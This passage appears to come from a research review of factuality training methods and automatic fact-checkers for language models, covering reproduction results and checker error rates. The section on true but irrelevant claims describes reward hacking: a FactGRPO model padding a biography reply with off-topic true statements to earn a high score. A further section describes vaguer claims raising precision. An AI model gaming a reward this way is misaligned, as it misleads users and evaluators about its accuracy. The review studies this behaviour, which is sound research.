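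Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning, about a tenth of the original number, which is an obvious explanation for FactGRPO's shortfall. But the supervised fine-tuning stage before it also fell short, and the shorter run cannot explain that. Chen and colleagues reported that fine-tuning alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. With the same 3,000 released examples, Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% before fine-tuning and 35.3% after it. The untrained models' scores differ partly because the two groups used different sets of people.

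KnowRL's result reproduced, but its measure, accuracy on answered questions, can rise even when a model gets fewer questions right. The released model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% on this measure, but it refused 93% of the 500 questions and got two right, compared with nine for the model it started from. Amatya and colleagues also trained models with the method themselves. In four runs that used the released code's settings, skipped the initial supervised stage, or did both, the models ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. In a run that included that stage and then used the paper's settings, the model refused about 0.2%.

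### One model and one set of questions

For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and scored its long answers with VeriScore. Each precision figure is an average over answers, and an answer with no claims scores zero. In the last two columns, a claim counts only if it is both supported and relevant to the prompt, as judged by a language model.

These are the results for 490 biographies, with K at 20:

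| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

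And these are the results for 248 general factual prompts from Alpaca Fact, with K at 19:

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 29.4 | 19.9 | 61.8% | 49.1% | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 26.6 | 18.2 | 62.1% | 50.0% | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 28.1 | 18.1 | 59.8% | 48.4% | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 33.1 | 20.8 | 58.2% | 47.1% | 50.0 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 17.6 | 62.4% | 47.1% | 48.9 |
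| FAITH | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1% | 9.7% | 1.2 |

Only two gains over the untrained model are statistically significant, both on biographies. FAITH's relevant precision is higher because its answers average about three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Answers that short give little more than a profession, so they contain few claims that could be wrong. Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, so asking for a biography is a poor test of their method, although Amatya and colleagues consider it within FAITH's stated scope.

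The other statistically significant gain is FactGRPO's 1.7 points of F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is no longer significant if K rises from 20 to 23, the median number of claims after the researchers added another model to the comparison. The reward may also not be the cause of the gain, since F1 was higher before reinforcement learning than after it when the relevance filter was removed. The untrained model scored 37.0, compared with 39.4 after supervised fine-tuning and 38.3 after reinforcement learning.

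The test could detect a difference of 1.7 points, so it would easily have detected a gain of 20. The models that Amatya and colleagues trained therefore did not have the large improvements reported in the original papers. KnowRL made biographies significantly less accurate.

Two methods made the model much worse at short questions. With FactGRPO, the share of wrong answers on 1,000 SimpleQA questions rose from 15.4% to 53.4%, because the model refused half as often and guessed instead. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model. Like the biography-only experiments, FactGRPO trains on long answers, which can make a model worse at short ones. Almost all of FactGRPO's decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

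### How true but irrelevant claims earn reward

In one early run, the FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some well-known designers. This response received 0.93 for the factual part of the reward.

The reward's first term, F/(T + 1) for F supported claims out of T, makes this possible. An answer that only admits ignorance contains no claims and scores 0/1 = 0, while thirteen true statements about garden design score 13/14 = 0.93. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, so the honest answer still scores lower. Similarly, a request for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin produced an account of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

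Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and show that the reward rises with the number of irrelevant true claims. This shows that the reward is flawed, but not that the model learned to exploit it through training. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that write long answers. Counting only relevant claims lowered FactGRPO's biography precision by 4.1 points and the untrained model's by 6.8, so the untrained model also made irrelevant claims. On the general prompts, FactGRPO's precision fell more than the untrained model's (15.3 points compared with 12.7).

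Chen and colleagues had described the same problem and added the relevance term to prevent it. In the reproduction, the term made no measurable difference, but the average reward hardly rose during the 400 steps, so the model had learned little from any part of the reward.

### How much the scores depend on the checker

Amatya and colleagues also examined the measurements. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answer, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. It also counted near-duplicates separately, such as two statements that the same woman was a community leader. Requiring claims to be relevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the general prompts.

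The source of evidence mattered more. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The finding that the methods don't help therefore depends partly on which evidence is used, and FActScore uses Wikipedia.

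Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them on 84%. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it underestimates precision. The relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true loss from irrelevant claims is probably smaller than reported.

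A checker that misses many true claims also makes real improvements look smaller. Suppose VeriScore accepts 351 of 1,000 claims. At the rates above, about 340 of the accepted claims and 227 of the 649 rejected claims are supported. VeriScore therefore accepts 60% of the 567 supported claims and 2.5% of the 433 unsupported ones. A true gain of five points would appear as 5 × (0.60 − 0.025), or about 2.9 points. This assumes that the error rates are the same for every model and apply to claims on which the two people disagreed. Shrinkage of this size could hide a small gain but not one of 20 points.

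### Lighter training than the originals

The shared test used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's own parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Each method had only one training run, often on a reduced budget, so the variation between runs is unknown. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or full training might give different results.

The shared test also departed from the idea behind FLAME, which is to train a model on its own answers to factual instructions. Amatya and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1 8B on reused answers from Llama-2 70B. The resulting model scored slightly lower on FLAME's own reward than Llama-3.1 8B had before this training. Because the training did not raise the reward, the result is weak evidence about whether raising it would make answers more accurate.

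Amatya and colleagues asked all five groups about discrepancies between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time of writing. They supplied the missing data for the correction step and confirmed that they had lost one of its configuration files. The other four groups may have explanations that the study could not include.

### What follows for transfer from biographies

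If training doesn't make biographies more accurate, there is no gain to carry over to other subjects. The evidence of a gain is better for FactTune than for the five methods in the study. Human raters confirmed the gain on a small sample, and three other groups that ran versions of the method measured gains of about four to eight points on biographies. Those three results all rely on FActScore, and they are much smaller than the 19 points that Tian and colleagues reported for Llama-2.

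Ren and colleagues also tested a version of FactTune, as a baseline, on short questions. One model's refusals on SimpleQA rose from 21% to 56%, and its correct answers fell from seven to one out of 300. With five sampled answers per question, the share of attempted questions it got right fell from 7.5% to 3.5%. A second model's refusals barely changed under the same sampling, but that share also fell, from 4.9% to 2.7%. This adds to the evidence that gains in long answers may not extend to short ones.

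Biography-only training with DPO raised scores on other subjects by 1.6 to 3.2 points, and these gains are more doubtful than those on biographies because they are smaller. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different source of evidence could reverse the ranking of models about a point apart, and that judging relevance could change a score by more than ten points. Repeating the medical test with a second checker and several training runs would show whether its 1.6-point gain is real.

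FactAlign offers better evidence that accuracy training can carry over to new subjects when the form of the question stays the same. Like a biography prompt, each of its prompts is a request for a general account of one specific thing, such as a person, an event or a company. Huang and Chen trained gemma-2b on 19 of the 38 topics and tested it on all 38.

| Training | F1@100 on the 19 training topics | F1@100 on the 19 other topics |
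|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| general data only | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| factual questions on 19 topics | 76.5 | 72.2 |

Adding factual questions to the general data raised F1@100 by 7.0 points on the training topics and 4.0 on the others, so 57% of the gain carried over. But 19 topics are far more varied than biographies alone. Huang and Chen also report no precision figures for this test, and F1@100 rises when a model writes more, so the gain on the other topics may have come mostly from longer answers.

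## Whether automatic fact-checkers measure the same thing in every subject

After training on biographies, Llama-2-7B-Chat gained only 1.6 points of factual precision on medical questions. The model may have improved very little, or FActScore may have missed part of the improvement. To find out which, people would have to check the same answers by hand, separately for each subject. Most validations of automatic fact-checkers cover only biographies or combine several subjects into one figure.

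### How human raters and FActScore disagreed

Tian and colleagues are an exception, because their human check of 25 answers per model covered biographies and medical questions separately. This table shows how far FActScore's figures were from the raters' before and after training:

| | Human raters | FActScore | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before | 58.2% | 66.9% | +8.7 |
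| Biographies, after | 84.6% | 92.1% | +7.5 |
| Medical, before | 66.2% | 53.4% | −12.8 |
| Medical, after | 83.8% | 80.6% | −3.2 |

Compared with the raters, FActScore overestimated the accuracy of biographies and underestimated that of medical answers. Before training, the model was 13.5 points more accurate on biographies than on medicine according to FActScore, but eight points less accurate on biographies according to the raters. After training, biographies were still 11.5 points ahead on FActScore, while the raters found almost no difference. So when FActScore measures a gap in accuracy between two subjects, part of that gap may come from errors in the scoring.

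The choice of source doesn't explain the disagreement, because the raters also worked from a Wikipedia article. But they counted the facts and errors themselves instead of using FActScore's list of claims. A rater might count "a sudden, severe headache" as one fact where FActScore counts two or three. Tian and colleagues also used a relevance check in their medical tests but not for biographies. If they used it in this comparison, it would have lowered only the medical scores.

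FActScore's medical gain is also oddly large. As the earlier estimate for VeriScore showed, a scorer with constant error rates can only make a gain look smaller, because it multiplies the true gain by the difference between the share of true claims and the share of false claims it accepts. FActScore's gain was 0.95 times the raters' gain on biographies (25.2/26.4), which is consistent with constant error rates, but 1.55 times the raters' gain on medical questions (27.2/17.6). If the raters were right, FActScore must have become less strict with medical answers as the model changed.

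One possible reason is that training produced plainer sentences, which are easier to split and check. In the preprint, GPT-4 rated the trained Llama-1 model less conversational than the untrained one on 31 of 40 questions. Another possible reason is inconsistent rating of so few answers. Either way, the true effect of biography training on medical answers could be larger or smaller than 1.6 points.

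Tian and colleagues also compared FActScore's error counts with GPT-4's and found them highly correlated. But they rescaled GPT-4's counts separately for each subject, so the comparison can't show whether FActScore is stricter in one subject than in the other.

### Claims that do not stand alone

FActScore checks each claim by itself against a single article. Even for biographies, this sometimes fails because the article omits a fact. The Wikipedia article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but the article on Arbore does not mention the job. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by one version of the scorer. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and in 7%, the claim made sense only in context. Min and colleagues warn against using FActScore for nuanced or debatable statements.

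Such statements are common outside biographies. The table below traces three of them through the scorer. The medical statement comes from *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025), which ran FActScore's splitting step on it. The historical statement comes from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), but its split here is only an illustration. The software statement comes from *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024).

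| Statement in the answer | Claim after splitting | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| If the tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may suggest a specialist who knows them better | The tests are rare | unsupported, though the answer never asserted it |
| | The tests are uncommon | unsupported, for the same reason |
| | They may recommend that you see a specialist | supported by almost any passage about referrals |
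| Andrew Johnson's impeachment set the precedent that impeachment is for serious misconduct, not political disagreement | Andrew Johnson was impeached | supported |
| | His impeachment set a precedent | supported only if the article takes this view |
| | Impeachment should be for serious misconduct | unsupported, because it is a principle and not an event |
| A lighting add-on for a game does not work with version 0.5 of another add-on, Sodium | The add-on is incompatible with Sodium 0.5 | depends on the date of the source |

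The medical advice no longer includes the circumstances in which it applies, so the scorer can reject statements the answer never made or accept a recommendation without checking those circumstances.

Splitting the historical example removes its important part, the link between one trial and later practice. Song and colleagues give a simpler case, the claim that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A source can confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. Where historians disagree about a cause, the verdict also depends on whose view the article presents.

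Zhao and colleagues' evidence for the software claim was a bug report about Sodium 0.5.0. A later release may have fixed the bug while the report stayed online. A fixed reference, by contrast, lacks newer information. Min and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, which cannot support a correct statement about a later version. Zhao and colleagues attributed only one of 119 unsupported claims to outdated information, so the problem may be rare. However, they reviewed only rejected claims, so they would have missed any outdated claim that the scorer had accepted.

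### SAFE: searching the web instead of one article

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, was an early attempt to score answers on any subject. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, SAFE checks claims against Google search results, which are more current than a fixed collection of articles. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites vague ones so they make sense alone, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and judges whether the search results support the rest.

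SAFE doesn't need one article per subject, but it still tries to check advice, opinions and examples as if they were facts. It also splits text using FActScore's instructions, with only a short task description added. SAFE was intended for 38 topics, but Song and colleagues point out that its developers evaluated it only on FActScore's biographies.

Huang and Chen replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia and reported very little effect on the results. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, which matter most for measuring errors. Long answers tend to contain more claims of both kinds, which raises the correlations even if the two versions disagree about individual claims. Huang and Chen did not report the comparison by topic.

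### VeriScore: checking only what search can settle

VeriScore extracts verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, adds that reliable outside sources should be able to confirm or refute the claim. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can tell what pronouns refer to and keep any conditions attached to a claim. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and another model reads up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it.

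Song and colleagues tested the extraction step on 120 texts from eight sources, including biographies, history questions and forum posts. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. They preferred VeriScore's claims even on biographies, the kind of text FActScore's instructions were written for.

The evidence for the checking step is more limited. Annotators used the search results to judge 320 claims from answers to eight sets of prompts. On the 50 claims that three people judged, all three agreed 82% of the time. The best open model that the researchers trained for this step reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human verdicts. These figures combine all the subjects, so they don't show whether the checker is as accurate on history as on people.

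The annotators found that the search results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore counts the last two groups, 144 claims in total, as unsupported, although the evidence contradicted only about 6% of them. A low score can therefore mean that an answer is wrong or that its claims are hard to look up.

Claims outside biographies are often harder to look up because they are more complex. In samples of 200 claims from each source, those from FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words, while those from GPT-4's explanations for the ELI5 forum averaged 12. If a search had a 90% chance of finding evidence for each part of a true claim, independently of the other parts, a true claim with four parts would pass only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

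Song and colleagues also read 80 claims from explanations and continuations of non-fiction books. The supported claims resembled encyclopedia entries, such as one about when Indigenous women in Australia gained the vote. The unsupported ones often combined facts that did not appear together in any single search result. One was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and the researchers found no evidence for or against it. A model rewarded according to these verdicts could raise its score on history by giving more dates and fewer explanations, without becoming more accurate about causes.

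VeriScore also sets a different standard for length in each subject. Its final score, F1@K, combines precision with the number of supported claims, and FactAlign uses it too. Song and colleagues set K for each set of prompts to the median number of claims in all models' answers. The table gives K and the scores of three models from the time, each based on 50 answers per set. The claims per sentence come from a separate test with GPT-4's answers.

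| Prompts | Verifiable claims per sentence | K | GPT-4o | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 2.08 | 26 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 20.3 |
| History questions | 1.90 | 21 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| ELI5 explanations | 1.71 | 21 | 71.7 | 57.9 | 42.2 |
| LongFact | 2.24 | 32 | 86.7 | 70.3 | 57.6 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.92 | 11 | 51.5 | 49.2 | 41.2 |

An answer with 12 supported claims out of 16 has a precision of 75% in any subject. It would score 57 as a biography, because 12 claims are fewer than half of the 26 expected, but 86 as a reply in a chatbot conversation. So scores from different rows are not comparable as measures of accuracy. Scores may not be comparable even within one subject. Luo and colleagues describe K, the expected number of claims, as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower threshold, and they used GPT-5 to run the scorer.

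Comparing models within a row avoids the problem of different values of K. Mistral scored higher than Qwen on biographies but lower on all the other sets in the table. Mistral may be relatively more accurate about people, or Qwen's answers may be longer or easier to verify in the other subjects. Either way, a model's rank on biographies doesn't reliably predict its rank on other subjects.

### MedScore: a scorer built for medical answers

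Huang and colleagues wanted a scorer that could handle conditions and advice. They took 300 patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. They then told Llama-3.1-405B to add explanations and sympathetic remarks to each doctor's reply without changing the advice. The resulting answers read like a chatbot's but stay close to what the doctor wrote.

In MedScore, the model that splits an answer into claims receives the whole answer as context, along with eight worked examples from medicine. Its instructions are to keep each condition attached to its claim, turn commands into statements, and leave out sympathy and remarks about the conversation. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the splitting steps of FActScore and VeriScore, checking the claims from all three in the same ways. Two annotators also judged whether the claims from three answers were valid, meaning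 complete, checkable and faithful to the original sentence.

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Valid claims in three answers | Supported by medical literature | Supported by the doctor's reply | Judged true by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 45.3% | 80.9% | 32.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 65.2% | 94.4% | 81.9% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 63.0% | 93.4% | 70.5% |

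The same answers scored from 32% to 94%, depending on how the researchers split them into claims and checked them. With the medical literature as evidence, the splitting method alone changed the score by 20 points. FActScore's splitting method produced many fragments that no evidence could support, which is consistent with its strictness in Tian and colleagues' medical test.

VeriScore extracted few claims, though most were valid. It extracted none from 44 of the 300 answers, or from 54% of the answers in a second collection, from Yahoo. One Yahoo answer to a question about losing weight quickly mentioned starvation and laxatives, then advised against them. FActScore's method extracted nine claims from it, including one about the meaning of the phrase "however do not recommend". MedScore's extracted three, including that starving oneself is not a healthy way to lose weight. VeriScore's extracted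 none. A general scorer can reasonably ignore advice, but advice is often the most important part of a medical answer.

Finding the right evidence was also difficult. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their medical collection because searches sometimes returned plots of medical films and television programmes. Even without it, they found that true claims were rejected mainly for lack of relevant passages. MedScore's 63% is still far too low if the doctors were mostly right.

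The evidence that MedScore splits answers better is limited, because it comes from only three answers and the group that designed the method took them from the collection used to develop it. A claim can also be valid without being true. For factuality training, the results are a reason for caution about FActScore in medicine, but the problem is probably smaller for FactTune than they suggest, because a question about the symptoms of a stroke calls for a factual list, with fewer conditions and less personal advice than a reply to a patient.

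### People without a Wikipedia page

Even among people, FActScore works only for those who have an article about them. Min and colleagues therefore sampled only people with Wikipedia pages, and Tian and colleagues chose both people and medical conditions the same way.

If a researcher added a local councillor who has no page, and the scorer rejected every claim for lack of evidence, all ten sampled biographies would score 0%. The training procedure discards ties, so it would discard all 45 possible pairs. In a test, an accurate biography and an invented one would both score 0%. Tian and colleagues' other scorer needs no page because it uses the consistency of a model's answers, but they tested it on the same well-documented people.

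The steep fall in ChatGPT's accuracy for obscure people was measured only on people who have a Wikipedia page. Its accuracy could be even lower for people without one.

Zhao and colleagues collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots. They found no Wikipedia page for 52% of the names, so a scorer that relies on Wikipedia would exclude about half of them. They searched Google for each name, kept usable pages from the top ten results, and used FActScore's method to check models' answers against those pages. They tested 15 models from 2024 or earlier.

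All eight models in one comparison did worse on names without a Wikipedia page, including two that could search the web. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. An answer scored 1 if every claim was supported, and 0 if any claim was unsupported or the model declined to answer. The drop could come partly from more refusals and partly from web pages that leave out true details. The comparison also covers names of all kinds of things, not just people, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

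Zhao and colleagues checked by hand the claims that the scorer rejected for 50 names and three models. Between 19% and 27% of these claims were not mistakes by the model. Because the rates were similar for all three models, they concluded that comparisons between models remain fair. They did not report whether the rates were similar across subjects, or for names with and without a Wikipedia page.

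Web evidence about less prominent people can also be inconsistent. One model described Dongmei Zhang as a deputy managing director at Microsoft Research Asia. One web page gave the same title, but another listed her as an assistant managing director, and the scorer rejected the claim. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims from the two models with web search and attributed about 18% of them to conflicts of this kind.

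Zhao and colleagues' prompts could help separate subject from format, because they all ask for a paragraph about what the model knows of a given name. In this format, 67.1% of Llama-3-8B's claims about people were supported, compared with 85.1% of its claims about computing. They tested existing models and did not train any on biographies. Giving the same prompts to a model before and after biography training would show whether its accuracy also improves on places, companies and software.

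Even this collection leaves out the least documented people, because Zhao and colleagues removed every name for which they found no usable web page. A private individual whom a user asks about would usually be in this group. A checker that relies on public sources cannot distinguish a true biography of such a person from an invented one. Declining to answer is often safest, but FActScore gives a model no credit for it.

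## What the training changes in the model

FactTune and similar methods use a fact-checker only during training. So if biography training makes later answers about treaties or diseases more accurate, the improvement must come from a change in the model itself. Three explanations of that change are plausible, and they imply different results on other subjects.

| Explanation | What the model learns | What to expect on other subjects |
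|---|---|---|
| style | to make fewer, plainer or vaguer claims | more accurate long answers, with less detail |
| omission | to leave out details it is unsure of | more accurate answers wherever its uncertainty is a good guide |
| knowledge | to make fewer mistakes on and around the training topics | gains that fade as the topic gets further from the training |

Suppose that before the training, a model writes a paragraph about the Treaty of Utrecht with the correct year, 1713, and a made-up number of delegates. If the training teaches it a plainer style, it might replace both details by calling the treaty an important settlement of the early eighteenth century. If it learns to omit what it doesn't know, it would keep the year and drop the number of delegates. If the training only improves its knowledge of the training topics and closely related ones, it would write much the same paragraph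 as before, unless it trained on people connected with the treaty.

Questions with short answers separate the explanations more clearly, because a short answer has no extra detail to leave out. On these questions, a plainer style doesn't improve accuracy, more caution leads to more refusals, and better knowledge leads to more correct answers. All three changes could happen together.

### How much the choice of words changes outside biographies

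Yuan and colleagues considered two reasons why biography training might fail on other prompts. The model may behave almost as it did before training (under-alignment), or it may pick up an irrelevant feature of the training answers, such as vague praise, and use it where it doesn't belong (over-alignment).

Yuan and colleagues compared the trained and original models one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The trained model writes an answer, and at each token the original model receives the same text up to that point and ranks the possible next tokens. A token counts as shifted if the original model ranks it lower than the trained model does. For example, if the trained model gives Marten Oskeld's birth year as 1934, but the original model ranks 1931 first and 1934 second, the year is a shifted token.

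For Llama-2-7B-Chat, shifted tokens were almost three times as frequent in biographies as in long answers to FAVA's mixed prompts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is under-alignment.

This is a reasonable account of the FAVA results, where about a third as many changes came with a little over a third as much improvement. But accuracy fell in every run on short questions (KUQA), and on questions with a false assumption (FPQA) it rose by tens of points for one model and fell by tens of points for the other. Accuracy could not change that much if the models behaved almost as before. The researchers did not count shifted tokens on either test.

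If the model has learned too little, more training should help. In the same paper, however, adding biography pairs made short answers much less accurate, and long answers soon stopped improving. The model may therefore be under-aligned for long answers and over-aligned for short ones. The count of shifted tokens also ignores which tokens shifted, so correcting a birth year counts the same as changing a conjunction.

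### Training on single facts

Yuan and colleagues suspected that a preference between two whole biographies gives the model too little information about which facts are wrong, so they added atomic preferences, which are training pairs about single facts. ChatGPT split the biographies into single-fact claims, and the model labeled each claim true or false several times. If the labels for a claim differed, a correct one and an incorrect one became a preference pair. This produced 2,063 extra pairs for each model.

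The table shows how much these pairs changed the scores compared with biography pairs alone. Each range covers the five training algorithms.

| Change in points | Biographies | FAVA | FPQA | KUQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +0.4 to +2.5 | +1.3 to +3.6 | −6.5 to +3.4 | −0.4 to +7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −1.7 to +1.9 | −4.5 to −1.5 | +10.2 to +32.5 | +3.4 to +16.4 |

The extra pairs improved Llama-2's long answers as intended, raising its FAVA scores with every algorithm. But they lowered Llama-3's FAVA scores with every algorithm, and none of the resulting models scored more than half a point above the untrained one. After DPO, for example, the extra pairs cut Llama-3's true claims per FAVA answer from 29.2 to 25.4 and barely changed the number of false claims.

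Llama-3 made its large gains on the two tests with short or corrective answers. A true-or-false verdict is also short, so the training again helped most with answers of a similar form. If the general problem were inattention to single facts, both models' long answers should have improved.

### Evidence for a plainer style

Vagueness can raise factual precision just as omission can. If a biography has six true claims and four false ones, replacing two false dates with vague but true statements raises its score from 60% to 80%.

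In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to say how confident it was in its claims. On biographies, even a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning was more accurate than a rival trained for correctness with reinforcement learning. They were surprised by this result and attribute it to a higher proportion of less "precise" claims that are still objective and correct.

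One example is a biography of Rory Byrne, who designed Formula One cars. The comparison model's version gave a birth year, several employers and the dates of his moves between them. The model trained to express confidence gave a 75% chance that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and expressed certainty that he had a profound impact on the sport. A fact-checker would probably accept that last claim, but it tells a reader little. Both models called Byrne British, although he is South African.

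Shorter answers are another sign of a change in style. When Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models to answer only from reasoning steps that they had labelled reliable, the models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Their scores still rose, and because those scores also reward the number of supported claims, the models can't just have cut text at random.

The biography-only experiments are harder to interpret. True claims per FAVA answer rose in Yuan and colleagues' DPO runs, which rules out the simplest version of the style explanation, that the models just write less. But the models could still be making vaguer claims. Comparing how many claims contain a name, a number or a date before and after training would be an easy check, but the paper does not report one.

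A habit of giving vague answers could also explain why Llama-3 so often failed to give the correct year on FPQA, but not why Llama-2 gave the correct year more often after training than before.

### Learning to leave out what the model does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give the clearest account of how training could teach selective omission. They call a training question unfamiliar if the model does badly on it before fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they measured this by sampling 12 answers to each question and counting the wrong ones.

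A model can't easily learn the answer to an unfamiliar question from one example. It can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. Kang and colleagues describe this as an intelligent "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples:

P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target answer or the reward for unfamiliar example i, and L is the training loss. They hypothesize that the model falls back on P_unf whenever a later question is also unfamiliar.

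In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. On new questions that the model knew little about, its predictions moved towards the distribution of answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training set.

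On TriviaQA, they compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly declined to answer them.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets on randomly chosen questions, it declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

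The comparison with random targets matters most for biography training. The training answers have to be cautious specifically about things the model being trained doesn't know. Preference pairs ranked by FActScore meet that condition only indirectly. Details the model doesn't know are more often wrong, so the preferred biographies contain fewer of them. This connection should be weaker when a different model wrote the biographies, because the two models will have different gaps in their knowledge.

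Rewards also affect whether a model guesses or refuses when a question is unfamiliar. In one experiment, a correct answer scored +2, and a wrong answer or a refusal scored −3. A random guess among four options then scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for refusing, and the trained model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When a refusal scored 0, the model refused to answer them.

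For long answers, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for every correct fact and −3 for every incorrect one. Including a detail that has probability p of being right changes the expected reward by 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, so the detail is worth including only if p is above 0.6. Unlike the threshold under factual precision, this one doesn't depend on how accurate the rest of the answer is.

Checking every answer with FActScore during reinforcement learning was too slow, so a reward model learned to predict the score, and its predictions could be wrong. GPT-3.5's answers contain many correct details that the reward model cannot verify, so training on them teaches it to give unfamiliar details high rewards. Unfamiliar details in Llama-2's own answers are mostly wrong, so training on those answers produces a reward model that gives such details low rewards, which Kang and colleagues call conservative.

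| Average share of true facts | Biographies | Plots of books and films |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The models trained with conservative rewards made at least as many true claims as the fine-tuned ones and far fewer false ones. When the researchers asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model's answer included a made-up small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The other model's answer was less informative but closer to the truth, describing the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

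These results make it plausible that models improve within a subject by leaving claims out. They don't show that models do the same on other subjects, because Kang and colleagues tested each model only on new questions of the kind it was trained on. For example, they never asked a model trained on biographies to describe a plot. They also used FActScore for both the training rewards and the final evaluation.

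Luo and colleagues ran experiments that help to separate omission from style. Before a model wrote its answer, they randomly changed some of the labels that marked steps in its reasoning as reliable or unreliable. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the labels affect what the model includes.

Two models were also trained without the labels, and both scored between 1.0 and 6.6 points lower on all five tests than when trained with them. On biographies, the labels account for 6.6 of Qwen3-14B's 11.2-point gain and 5.4 of Llama-3.1-8B's 12.9. The models made the rest of the gain without labels, so about half of the improvement may come from imitating more cautious answers. That looks more like learning a style, although a model can also learn selective omission from such answers without putting it into words.

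Refusing whole questions worked much worse than leaving out details. A baseline that trained Qwen3-14B to refuse questions lowered its average score on the five tests from 67.5 to 44.2, largely because a refusal contains no supported claims.

### Whether one sense of uncertainty serves every subject

A model that learns to leave out claims it is unsure of in biographies will do the same across other subjects only if it can recognize what it doesn't know in those subjects too, through a similar internal process. If its uncertainty about a birth date and its uncertainty about a drug dose have nothing in common internally, learning to omit doubtful birth dates may not lead it to omit doubtful doses.

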